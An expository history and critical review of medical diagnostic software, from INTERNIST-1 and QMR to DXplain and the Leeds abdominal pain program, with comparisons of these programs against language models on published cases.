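The program accepted the leading disease once it was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, or if it had no competitor. Miller and colleagues chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in only one disease. Until the lead was large enough, the program asked questions, and the scores determined which kind:

- If five or more diseases were within 45 points of the top, it asked about findings that are common in them, since a "no" could eliminate several.
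- If two to four were that close, it asked about findings that would separate their scores.
- If the runner-up was 46 to 89 points behind, it asked about findings that strongly suggest the leader.

Disease A leads B by 31 points, so the program looks for a question that will separate them. Suppose it asks about a blood test that has an evoking strength of 4 for A, does not appear in B's profile and has an import of 4. A positive result raises A to 66 and lowers B to −25. The lead is now 91, and the program concludes that the patient has A.

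The program looked only at A's lead, not at its total of 66. This let it reach a diagnosis by elimination, without a biopsy or other decisive test. Pople's *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (1982) cites an experiment in which a researcher named Sherman compared this method with one that accepted any disease whose score passed a fixed threshold. On the same 35 cases of birth defects, INTERNIST's method found the right syndrome in 34 and gave no answer in the other, while the threshold method found it in 30 and twice named a wrong one. The difference in errors was not statistically significant, but it fits the reasoning behind INTERNIST's method. Both times the threshold method was wrong, another disease had a very similar score, so INTERNIST's rule would have made the program wait.

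After each diagnosis, the program set aside the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest. It also gave extra points to related diseases. Alcoholic hepatitis can cause hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, so a diagnosis of alcoholic hepatitis added 40 points to the score for encephalopathy.

Miller and colleagues published a consultation about a woman over 55 whose case had appeared in a medical journal in 1969. The user entered 50 findings she had and 15 she did not. The program narrowed the liver problem to two diseases, and after a few questions about her skin and blood it settled on chronic active hepatitis. It then concluded that she also had fluid in the abdomen and hepatic encephalopathy, both of which hepatitis can cause. Throughout, it asked about her history and physical examination before expensive or risky tests.

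### The test on published case conferences

The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. In each case, an invited expert reasons from the patient's record to a diagnosis in front of colleagues, and a pathologist then gives the answer. The Pittsburgh team had used many of these cases to develop INTERNIST-1, so for the 1982 test they took cases from 1969, a year they had not used. They entered only the findings given to the expert and did not change the knowledge base during the test.

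INTERNIST-1's evaluators read the final diagnoses of 42 cases and kept the 19 in which the program's knowledge base included every major diagnosis. Those 19 patients had 43 confirmed major diagnoses in total. A diagnosis counted as correct if the program or doctor stated it outright or put it at the top of an unresolved list.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Treating doctors | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
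| Correct, stated outright | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, top of an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Confirmed diagnoses missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses, stated outright | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong diagnoses, top of an unresolved list | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The program correctly made 25 of the 43 diagnoses in these hard cases, compared with 28 for the hospital's treating doctors and 35 for the expert discussants. The discussants also stated more wrong diagnoses outright. In seven instances the program was right where the treating doctors or the discussant had failed.

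Choosing the cases this way favored the program. Miller and colleagues argued that a case with a missing diagnosis would not be a fair test, which is reasonable if the aim is to study the program's reasoning. But a doctor cannot know in advance whether a patient's disease is in the knowledge base, and in 23 of the 42 cases at least one major disease was not. The program compared the leading disease only with others in its knowledge base, so a missing disease could not prevent a wrong conclusion. The team also knew the final diagnoses before anyone translated the cases into the program's vocabulary, which could have influenced the choice of terms. Miller and colleagues judged the program too unreliable for clinical use.

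### Errors about cause, anatomy and time

The most common error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Once the program had diagnosed a disease, it attributed to that disease every finding in the disease's profile. But the profile listed both the effects of a disease and the conditions that lead to it, without distinguishing them. In one case the program used hepatic encephalopathy to explain a patient's low blood potassium. Low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium.

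The program made another error because it lacked anatomical knowledge. Something was pressing on a patient's stomach from outside, and the program could not determine whether it was the pancreas or the liver. It diagnosed liver cancer when the patient had pancreatitis.

The program also could not represent the order of events. Miller gives the example of appendicitis, in which pain typically starts around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours and is followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, might have had pain on the lower right and fever for a long time before the pain near the navel began. The entries for the two patients would differ only in whether the abdominal pain was "acute" or "chronic".

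The scoring had a fault like the one Adams had found in MYCIN's certainty factors. A patient with too much processed bilirubin (a bile pigment) in the blood usually has it in the urine too, but the program counted these as two separate pieces of evidence. This gave too much weight to the most common explanation of a group of related findings.

### CADUCEUS and the person-century

As a remedy, Pople proposed a successor called CADUCEUS, which would restore some of the physiology that the team had removed. It would have a network of intermediate conditions between the findings and the diseases. For a jaundiced patient, a simple blood test would show which form of bilirubin was in excess. If it was the processed form, liver enzymes might then show whether the cause was blocked bile or damaged liver cells. Each step would narrow the possibilities before anyone considered a biopsy.

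Pople knew from the abandoned first program that if a program has to trace every finding through a long chain of causes, it can easily miss the one disease where the chains meet. But the program still needs the detailed physiology to check that a disease really explains a finding. He therefore planned to add a classification of diseases by organ and cause, which would give the program a quicker route to the likely area.

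He had hoped to extract the new knowledge from the old profiles automatically, but they left out too much of the physiology. Medical journals were little help because few articles recorded in any standard way how an illness develops over time. A grant report on the database Grantome describes prototype programs for CADUCEUS and a knowledge base converted only for diseases of the liver and bile ducts. Miller recalls that Myers finally said he had already put a person-decade into INTERNIST-1 and did not have another person-century left. Pople continued with CADUCEUS, while Miller and Myers kept the existing profiles and built a different program around them.

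### QMR and the end of the oracle

Their new program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), ran on a personal computer. INTERNIST-1 had required an account on a computer at Stanford, and a consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, including the time to translate the case into the program's vocabulary. INTERNIST-1 users had to enter each term exactly, such as ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT, while QMR accepted "PAI ABD RUQ" for the same term.

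QMR worked at three levels. At the simplest, it was an electronic textbook that could list the findings of a disease or the diseases that most resembled a given one, such as gout. At the middle level, the doctor entered a few puzzling findings and got a ranked list of diseases or combinations of diseases that could explain them. Given fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, QMR listed 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart valves at the top. The doctor could also propose a diagnosis and see which findings supported it, which expected findings were absent and what to check next. The third level was a full consultation like INTERNIST-1's.

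The doctor now decided which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), Miller and his fellow developer Fred Masarie explained why they had changed their minds about the earlier approach. In the "Greek oracle" model, a doctor gave the program a whole case and received a diagnosis. They believed this ambitious model was partly why doctors were reluctant to adopt diagnostic expert systems.

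Miller's history adds that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult, so a program that does the whole job spends most of an hour on work they could do themselves. The doctor also knows things missing from a list of findings, such as how the illness has affected the patient's life and how the patient responded to treatment. Faster computers could shorten the session, but they would not supply that knowledge.

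### The case for the older aim

Pople had already argued for a more ambitious program in 1982. Many diagnostic programs of the time could choose well among a fixed list of diseases if the doctor knew which list to use. Pople thought that doctors who knew this seldom needed help, and that the hard cases were those in which they did not know what kind of problem the patient had. He also cited research showing that people hold on to their first view of a problem, sometimes against overwhelming evidence. A doctor with the wrong idea may explain away a finding that does not fit, or never ask the question that would reveal the mistake.

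This is a serious difficulty for a program that the doctor controls, because a doctor who is sure of the wrong diagnosis may never open QMR, or may use it only to check that diagnosis. Myers had started the project because doctors failed to think of diseases they knew about, and INTERNIST-1 was designed to suggest such diseases unprompted. Its seven successes where doctors had failed are modest evidence that it could do so. QMR kept some of this ability in its ranked lists and full consultations, but the doctor had to choose to use them.

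QMR also took skill to use. When the team taught it at meetings of the American College of Physicians, they found that a one-hour lecture and demonstration was not enough, even for very capable doctors. The doctors needed to work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them. *Are Medical Decision Support Systems Helpful?* (Alper, 2006) reports that the more sophisticated functions could take up to six months to master. Alper, a practicing internist who had worked on the commercial version, found it ironic that a tool meant to improve on the human brain took so much brain power to use.

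Masarie left the university in 1990 to start a company that sold QMR, and First Databank, a supplier of drug information, bought the company a year or two later. Berner and colleagues compared QMR with three rival programs in 1994, and researchers later ran trials of doctors using it. According to Alper, several hundred doctors subscribed at its peak. Sales then fell, and Miller suspected that poor training was to blame. Students had once written the profiles for free, but adding profiles and keeping them current was now expensive, and the company became unwilling to pay for the work as sales fell. It issued the last update in 2001.

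## DXplain, tested against rival programs and against language models

DXplain, a program similar in design to QMR, is still in use. A doctor enters a patient's findings, and the program returns a ranked list of diseases that could explain them. Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston began developing it in 1984 and released it in 1986 with profiles of about 500 diseases.

### What DXplain stores and how it ranks diseases

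By 2025 DXplain had more than 2,680 disease profiles and a vocabulary of over 6,100 findings. An older description by Massachusetts General Hospital gives an average of 53 findings per profile. Like INTERNIST-1, DXplain assigns findings numbers for frequency, evoking strength and import.

DXplain also gives each disease two ratings. One places it in one of four classes, from very common to very rare. The other, from 1 to 5, reflects how much harm could follow if the doctor failed to consider it. Edward Hoffer, one of the program's builders, told Proto (2015), a medical magazine, that in a close call the more life-threatening disease ranks first. If chest pain fitted a strained muscle and a heart attack about equally well, for example, the heart attack would rank higher. A disease's place on the list therefore reflects how dangerous it is as well as how likely it is.

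The hospital calls the ranking method a modified form of Bayesian logic. In outline, such a method starts from how common each disease is, then raises or lowers its rank with each finding. This works badly when the findings are vague. Fever, chills and anemia, for example, fit many diseases weakly, so common diseases fill the top of the list, and a rare disease may not appear at all even when it is the correct diagnosis. For this reason, some versions of the program show the leading rare diseases separately.

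If the doctor clicks on a disease, the program shows which of the patient's findings support it and what else would be worth checking. It also points out findings that would be unusual for that disease.

### How it outlasted its rivals

Keeping such a program current mostly means reading. DXplain's medical editors, Hoffer and the pediatrician Mitchell Feldman, regularly scanned more than 100 journals and turned textbook words such as "often" and "seldom" into numbers. Hoffer told Proto that very little of the literature bears on diagnosis. He said there might be 200,000 articles on pancreatic cancer, but he wanted the four in which major medical centers reviewed their last 200 patients. When the editors couldn't find an answer in the literature, they asked specialists.

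DXplain belongs to a hospital, which maintains it in a research laboratory and licenses it to institutions, whereas QMR's upkeep depended on a company's sales. Hoffer co-wrote a paper on DXplain in 1987 and was still working on the program in 2025. This continuity probably explains DXplain's survival better than any advantage in its reasoning, since QMR used much the same kinds of numbers. The hospital also kept changing how it delivered the program, using a dial-up network in 1987, adding a version for personal computers in 1991 and launching a website in 1996. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) reviewed studies of 11 diagnostic programs and noted that at least six were no longer on sale.

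In November 2026 the hospital was still offering annual licenses to hospitals, medical schools and health care organizations, with a free one-month evaluation. The hospital says tens of thousands of doctors and medical students have used DXplain since 1986, but that figure includes everyone who ever tried it, so it is a poor guide to how many use it now.

Most doctors do not use programs of this kind. Hoffer thought a large part of the reason was that they did not realize they needed one. He cited a 2013 experiment in which doctors diagnosed written cases and rated their confidence from one to ten. On fairly straightforward cases they were right about 55 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 7.2. On hard cases they were right 6 percent of the time, but their confidence fell only to 6.4. Doctors this confident will seldom open a diagnostic program, which was also QMR's weak point.

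Hoffer hoped to connect DXplain to electronic medical records so it could check every case in the background and alert the doctor. With a grant from CRICO, a malpractice insurer, Feldman and a colleague built a tool that extracts findings from the text of a patient's record and passes them to DXplain.

### Four programs and 105 difficult cases

Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, tested DXplain and QMR alongside Iliad and Meditel, two other commercial programs for internal medicine. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients. Each program received the findings in its own vocabulary, and the researchers compared its list of diseases with the experts' list of reasonable diagnoses. The study kept cases whose diagnosis was missing from a program's knowledge base, unlike the 1982 test of INTERNIST-1.

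Depending on the program, the right diagnosis appeared somewhere on the list in 52 to 71 percent of cases. On average, the experts considered only 19 to 37 percent of the diseases listed reasonable for that patient. The programs also left out more than half of the diagnoses on the experts' own lists.

However, each program suggested about two diseases per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant, the kind of reminder Myers had hoped for. No program came first on every measure, and Berner and colleagues recommended all four only for physicians who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest.

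In *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) returned to the same 105 cases and found that the number of diseases a program suggested had no relation to whether the right one was among them. It did matter whether the disease was in the program's knowledge base.

### The right answer somewhere on a list

Studies of these programs often report the share of lists that contain the right disease as "diagnostic accuracy". Riches and colleagues objected to the term and used "accurate diagnosis retrieval" instead. Across the studies they pooled, the rate was 70 percent, with very wide variation. A doctor using such a program still has to decide which entry is right, and the retrieval rate does not measure how much the list helps with that.

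The order of the list helps somewhat. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* reports that in the 1994 test, the programs placed the right diagnosis among their first five or ten diseases in about 35 to 45 percent of cases. In another test, on 117 cases, DXplain's first suggestion was right 33 percent of the time, according to *An open access medical knowledge base for community driven diagnostic decision support*.

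The wrong entries can do harm if the doctor takes them seriously. Suppose a doctor orders ten tests to rule out ten diseases the patient does not have, and each test has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A false alarm may lead to a biopsy or a drug the patient does not need. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* concludes that investigating everything on such lists would be impractical and expose patients to undue risk. When Proto brought up the cost of unnecessary tests, Hoffer answered that no professional would test for all 12 diseases just because a program had listed them. That is probably true of experienced doctors, but it again leaves the user to decide which diseases to test for.

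Retrieval rates also don't measure whether the list omits other important diseases. Two lists with the right diagnosis in eighth place get the same score, even if one omits a disease that could kill the patient within hours and that the doctor ought to exclude first. DXplain's rating for the harm of missing a disease is meant to address this, but a test that scores only the final diagnosis gives no credit for it.

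### DXplain against ChatGPT and Gemini

*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer et al., 2025) compared DXplain with two language models, GPT-4 (through ChatGPT) and Gemini 1.5, on 36 difficult cases from three academic medical centers. Definitive tests, follow-up or autopsy had confirmed the final diagnoses. The team had received the cases more than 20 years earlier and found no sign that anyone had published them, so the language models had probably not seen the answers in training.

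DXplain could not read the cases as ordinary text, as the language models did, so six doctors from outside its team marked the findings in them, with three doctors reading each case. Feldman and Hoffer kept the findings that at least two of the three had marked and translated them into DXplain's vocabulary. The language models were instructed to act as the discussant at a hospital conference and list at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. Halfway through, Gemini replied that it was only a language model and could not answer, so the researchers had to reword the request.

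A system earned five points if the right diagnosis was among its first five, four if it was in places six to ten, and so on down to one point for places 21 to 25. The maximum for 36 cases was 180 points. The table's figures for DXplain come from the version of the test in which it received all the findings, not just those the doctors thought relevant.

| | DXplain | ChatGPT (GPT-4) | Gemini 1.5 |
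|---|---|---|---|
| **With laboratory results** | | | |
| Right diagnosis listed | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| Right diagnosis in first five | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |
| Points out of 180 | 105 | 91 | 85 |
| **Without laboratory results** | | | |
| Right diagnosis listed | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| Right diagnosis in first five | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |
| Points out of 180 | 79 | 63 | 62 |

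DXplain scored highest in both halves of the test, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With laboratory results, its lead over ChatGPT came from three patients. Gemini listed the right diagnosis among its first five more often without the laboratory results than with them, which suggests how much chance can affect a sample this small. The hospital group, Mass General Brigham, overstated the results in the title of its press release, *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*, although it mentioned the lack of significance in the text.

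The study also calls for some caution because Feldman and Hoffer, who helped build DXplain, designed the comparison and entered the cases. They did not know the diagnoses when they entered them, which removes the most obvious source of bias. But as DXplain's editors they were unusually good at finding the right term in its vocabulary, and an ordinary doctor would probably have entered the cases less skillfully. DXplain's knowledge base also contained all 36 diagnoses, which favored it just as the choice of cases had favored INTERNIST-1.

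Feldman and colleagues reported that DXplain failed to list the right diagnosis in nine cases. In one, a patient with aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, had been in pain for three weeks, and DXplain's profile of the disease counted such a long history too heavily against that diagnosis. In another, the profile of a blood disorder lacked one of the patient's laboratory findings. An editor can correct both errors once somebody notices them.

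Another result on the same 36 cases makes ChatGPT's score harder to interpret. Feldman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rutledge in which GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis in its first six in 61 percent of cases. They thought this agreed well with their own 64 percent, since they had counted the first 25. But in their test, GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis in its first five only 36 percent of the time, and one extra place is unlikely to explain the gap. The wording of the request or the strictness of the judges may have affected the scores as much as the difference between DXplain and ChatGPT did.

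The two language models in the study also date from March 2024, and OpenAI and Google had replaced both well before the end of 2026.

### Twenty-one models and an all-or-nothing score

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, April 2026) tested 21 language models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and answered questions at every stage, first about the differential diagnosis, then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. Each model went through every case three times.

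The models did best on the final diagnosis. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, all of them got it right more than 90 percent of the time when given the full information. Their failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80 percent. Rao and colleagues concluded that language models settle on a single answer too early, where a doctor would keep several possibilities open, and that patients should not rely on them without a doctor's supervision.

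The 80 percent failure rate depends heavily on the scoring. Models had to select every correct option from a list, and an answer failed if it missed one or included a wrong one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85 percent of the time, with independent errors. It will get all ten right about 20 percent of the time (0.85¹⁰), which is a failure rate of 80 percent. A model probably has fewer chances to make a mistake when it gives a final diagnosis.

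The study's other figures suggest a much smaller weakness than failing four times out of five. Overall accuracy, which seems to have included credit for partly correct answers, ranged from 81 to 90 percent. In the researchers' statistical analysis of individual questions, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for the differential diagnosis than for the final diagnosis. That is still a substantial gap, and the differential was the weakest stage for nearly every model.

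Rao and colleagues also introduced a combined score, PrIME-LLM, that makes the models look weaker than plain accuracy does. The score is the area of a pentagon whose corners represent a model's accuracy on five kinds of task. Since area grows with the square of length, a model that scores 88 percent on all five tasks gets 0.88², or 0.77. The best model, Grok 4, scored 0.78. The score penalizes uneven performance, as intended, but it ranked the models in almost the same order as plain accuracy.

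In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, Susana Manso García, a Spanish general practitioner, called the study well designed and agreed with its main conclusion. She also pointed out that the cases were public, so the models might have seen them in training, and that medical students did the grading. The models had no access to search or other tools, so the results may understate what they can do. The researchers also left the optional reasoning settings off. No doctors answered the same questions, so the study doesn't show how often a doctor would have passed the all-or-nothing test.

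### Newer models on harder patients

Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, tested models on the Massachusetts General Hospital case conferences, the same series used to test INTERNIST-1 in 1982. In 377 cases, they gave the models the patient's history one event at a time. After the first event, OpenAI's o3 model listed the right diagnosis in 27 percent of cases. By the fifth event, its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points. This supports Rao and colleagues' view that the start of a case is the hardest part for a language model, but much of the difficulty may come from the case itself, because one event may not provide enough information for anyone to name the disease.

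Buckley and colleagues also built CaBot, a program that lets a language model look up similar past cases and search 1.6 million abstracts of medical papers before it answers. They tested a GPT-5.4 version on the referral letters of 72 patients whose own doctors had been unable to diagnose them. CaBot named the specific disease or the responsible gene for 46 of them (64 percent) and ranked it first for 35.

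This is impressive for patients whom several doctors had failed to diagnose, but some of the answers CaBot had to match were less certain than others. For 46 of the 72 patients, the reference answer was the leading hypothesis of specialists who had reviewed the records. The other 26 had been diagnosed through the specialists' full evaluation, and CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 13 of them. Some of the letters also mentioned the eventual diagnosis. In a set of 26 cases whose letters did not, CaBot named the diagnosis in eight.

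None of these tests includes DXplain, so the only direct comparison is still the one with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. Even so, language models are now very probably better at naming the disease, because DXplain's advantage over GPT-4 was too small to rule out chance, and Rao and colleagues found that newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. DXplain's remaining advantages are that it always gives the same answer for the same findings and can show which entries in its knowledge base produced it.

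Newer models have not removed the problem of lists, however, because any list of ten candidates for one disease is bound to be about 90 percent wrong. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* reports that GPT-4 included the right diagnosis among its first ten in 87 percent of 392 published cases and ranked it first in 55 percent.

### Using both together

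Feldman and colleagues favor combining the two kinds of program. A language model could read the patient's notes and enter the findings into DXplain, which would spare doctors the typing that has discouraged them since MYCIN. Their preliminary work suggests this can be done reliably. They also propose asking a language model to justify diagnoses that DXplain missed, which could help the editors find errors in the knowledge base.

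*Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* (Vaidya and Hughes, 2026) describes a chatbot, built on the Mayo Clinic's own medical knowledge, that clinicians can already question about diagnosis and care in more than 35 specialties. Here the specialists' knowledge supports the language model's answers, whereas in Feldman's plan the language model prepares the data and DXplain ranks the diagnoses.

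The 36 cases give a rough idea of how much combining the three systems could help. The language models listed six of the nine diagnoses that DXplain missed, so at least one system listed the correct diagnosis in 33 cases. But to get that coverage, a doctor would have had to read three lists of 25 diseases for every patient.

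## The Leeds abdominal pain program and the difficulty of moving between hospitals

DXplain's editors got their numbers from the medical literature. In the early 1970s, a team at the University of Leeds in England, led by the surgeon Tim de Dombal, had done the more laborious work of counting how often each symptom occurred in real patients with sudden abdominal pain. Their program, AAPHelp, used the counts to calculate the probability of each likely cause. It had no if-then rules, so it was a statistical program rather than an expert system in the usual sense. But it served the same purpose, and unlike MYCIN, it was used in ordinary hospitals.

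Surgeons treating sudden abdominal pain can do harm by waiting too long or by operating unnecessarily. During a delay, an inflamed appendix may perforate and spill its contents into the abdomen. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, put the death rate at 1.7 percent for patients with a perforated appendix and 0.3 percent for other appendicitis patients. But about half of hospital patients with sudden abdominal pain have "non-specific" pain, which has no identifiable cause and usually goes away by itself, so operating on them is unnecessary.

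Diagnosing abdominal pain suited a computer because seven diagnoses, including non-specific pain, covered more than 97 percent of the patients in the team's unit, and an operation often showed which was right. The doctor filled in a paper form, and the team entered the answers into the computer. The original machine weighed 4.7 tonnes and could take 20 minutes to produce a result, according to *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026).

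Hasman recounts in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the team checked whether different doctors interpreted each question in the same way, dropped the questions that failed and defined the rest precisely. When the team replaced the frequencies counted from patients with doctors' estimates, the program became significantly less accurate. This result raised doubts about rival ways of handling uncertainty that relied on specialists' estimates, such as MYCIN's certainty factors.

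### Bayes' rule with two findings

The program used Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In an invented example, 30 percent of patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis. Tenderness in the lower right abdomen occurs in 80 percent of appendicitis patients and 20 percent of the others. Pain that has moved from the navel occurs in 70 percent of appendicitis patients and 30 percent of the others. If the two findings are independent within each group, a patient with both has an 80 percent chance of having appendicitis.

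Out of 1,000 patients, 300 have appendicitis, and 168 of them (300 × 0.8 × 0.7) have both findings. Of the 700 without appendicitis, 42 (700 × 0.2 × 0.3) have both. So 168 of the 210 patients with both findings, or 80 percent, have appendicitis.

In general, let *p* be the share of patients with appendicitis, *a*₁ and *a*₂ the shares of those patients with each finding, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the shares among everyone else. Then

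P(appendicitis | both findings) = *p a*₁*a*₂ / (*p a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *p*) *b*₁*b*₂).

The Leeds program did the same with seven diagnoses and about three dozen findings. It calculated a product for each diagnosis, then divided each product by the sum of all seven.

The result depends heavily on *p*. If only 10 percent of a hospital's patients have appendicitis, then among 1,000 patients, 100 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 with appendicitis have both findings, and so do 900 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 54 without it. The probability of appendicitis for a patient with the same symptoms is then 56/110, or 51 percent.

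Multiplying the shares assumes that the findings are independent, both among patients with appendicitis and among those without it. MYCIN's formula for combining evidence also assumes independence. If the two findings overlapped as much as these percentages allow, 210 appendicitis patients and 140 others would have both, and the true probability of appendicitis would be 60 percent rather than 80. Liu and colleagues call this error double counting and note that it makes the predictions overoptimistic.

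### The test on 304 patients

De Dombal's team tested the program in 1971 on 304 emergency patients in their own unit at Leeds General Infirmary, and published the results the next year. They entered the findings that the registrar, a surgeon in training, had recorded on first seeing each patient. They did not show the program's answer to the doctors, so it could not influence the treatment.

The program's leading diagnosis was right for 279 patients, or 91.8 percent. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right for 242, or 79.6 percent, even though some of them saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program recognized 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior doctors recognized 75. It mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis in only six patients, compared with 27 for the senior doctors.

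The team scored strictly, counting as failures ten cases in which the patient's illness was not on the program's list or the doctors could not agree on the findings. But these were the builders' own figures, from the hospital where they had developed the program and trained people to use it.

### Eight hospitals and 16,737 patients

In the 1980s the team put the program on desktop computers, such as the Apple IIe, and replaced the Leeds counts with data on 6,000 patients from 13 countries. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986), by Adams, Chan, de Dombal and colleagues, reported a trial at eight British hospitals with more than 250 doctors. The trial compared 4,075 patients seen before the system arrived with 12,662 seen afterward.

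| | Baseline | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after tests and consultation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendicitis patients whose appendix had perforated before surgery | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Operations that found nothing needing emergency surgery | 313 a year | 174 a year |
| Patients put at risk by a bad decision, such as a day's delay to surgery | 0.9% | 0.2% |
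| Patients who died | 1.20% | 0.92% |

These are large improvements, and the trend in diagnostic accuracy was similar across hospitals. The evidence for a lower death rate is weaker. Adams and colleagues reported in their summary that mortality fell by 22 percent, but this figure is based on roughly 49 deaths in the baseline period and 116 in the longer test period. If the system had made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in three (p = 0.34).

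In the accuracy figures, a doctor who wrote down no diagnosis counted as wrong, and this happened much less often once the system was in place. Firm but wrong diagnoses fell from 44.0 to 31.3 percent, which accounts for about 13 of the 20 percentage points gained. The rest of the gain came from doctors leaving fewer diagnoses blank.

The program's leading diagnosis was right in 68.2 percent of the 5,739 cases in which the trial could check it, compared with 91.8 percent in Leeds in 1971. Accuracy fell partly because doctors chose not to enter some patients whose diagnosis was obvious. When Adams and colleagues added those patients, the figure rose only to just over 70 percent.

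### The computer, the form or the feedback

The program was one of several changes at the hospitals. Doctors also had to fill in a structured form for every patient, some received regular feedback on how often they had been right, and several hospitals had an assistant who followed up cases and helped run the computer. The trial compared one period with another, so anything else that changed in those years could also have affected the result, including the doctors' knowledge that someone was checking their work.

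De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the share of appendices that perforated before surgery fell from 36 percent to 4 percent during their first trial in Leeds, then moved back toward its old level after the trial ended in August 1972. They suggested that the doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of preparing information for a computer, as well as from the computer's advice.

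In the 1986 trial, the organizers tried to separate these effects by dividing 112 doctors at four of the hospitals into groups that used forms alone, forms and a computer, forms and feedback, or all three. Forms alone raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis from 45.7 to 56.7 percent. Accuracy was 64.8 percent with forms and a computer, and with all three, every hospital averaged at least 68 percent.

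On these figures, the form added 11 percentage points and the computer another eight. Adams and colleagues concluded from a statistical analysis that the two contributed about equally. Wong and colleagues, most of whom work at Leeds, conclude that changes in how doctors worked mattered more than the computer's advice, because doctors with forms and feedback but no computer were nearly as accurate as those with the full system. The two conclusions are compatible if the computer mainly helped doctors who got no feedback.

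Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, was harsher. He accepted that patients fared better after the system was introduced, but credited the forms and the feedback. He criticized the studies for poor design, bias and selective reporting, and thought future work should drop the computer and concentrate on the forms and feedback.

In a review for Britain's National Health Service, Liu and colleagues excluded the 1986 trial because it was not randomized and the eight hospitals had followed different protocols. They accepted only one study of how such tools affected patients, a 1992 paper by Wellwood and colleagues, which they described as a randomized trial of 40 doctors.

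However, this trial probably did not add new evidence. Its three groups with forms had 3,583 patients in total, and doctors admitted 1,332 of them to hospital. Adams and colleagues had reported the same two numbers for Whipps Cross Hospital in London during their test period. The trial's group without any tool had 689 admissions, the same as the Whipps Cross baseline. That group almost certainly consisted of patients from before the system arrived, so only the three groups with forms can be compared fairly with one another.

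| Doctors' support | Patients | Appendicitis cases the first doctor recognized | Patients admitted | Needless operations, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (probably the earlier baseline) | 1,610 | 28.4% | 42.8% | 1.9 |
| Forms | 1,598 | 42.4% | 38.2% | 1.5 |
| Forms and program | 986 | 47.9% | 38.5% | 1.2 |
| Forms, program and monthly feedback | 999 | 45.6% | 34.2% | 1.2 |

Adding the program to the forms did not change admissions. Doctors recognized slightly more cases of appendicitis, but with fewer than 100 such patients in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison may understate what the program could do, because doctors with a computer used it for only half of their eligible patients and had its output before making a diagnosis in only 39 percent of cases.

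The evidence therefore better supports crediting the improvement to the form, although the computer may have contributed. Liu and colleagues estimated that, under their assumptions, a paper checklist would also be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer program.

### Why the numbers did not travel

Wong and colleagues note that the Leeds program's accuracy dropped when doctors in Copenhagen tried it in the 1970s. Hasman describes two reasons why moving the program to another hospital could cause problems.

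One was referral, because family doctors and emergency departments decide which patients reach a surgeon, and their decisions vary from place to place. In Leeds in 1971, 28 percent of the 304 patients had appendicitis, compared with only 6 percent at Whipps Cross, where the emergency department saw many people who never needed a surgeon. If 6 percent of patients had appendicitis, the probability of appendicitis given the two findings in the invented example would be 37 percent rather than 80 percent.

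A hospital can correct for this by counting its own cases of appendicitis. But referral can also change how common each finding is. If family doctors send in mainly patients with a tender abdomen, tenderness will also be common among the hospital's patients without appendicitis. If it occurs in 40 percent of them instead of 20, and the rest of the example stays the same, the correct probability is 67 percent, but a program using the old counts would still give 80.

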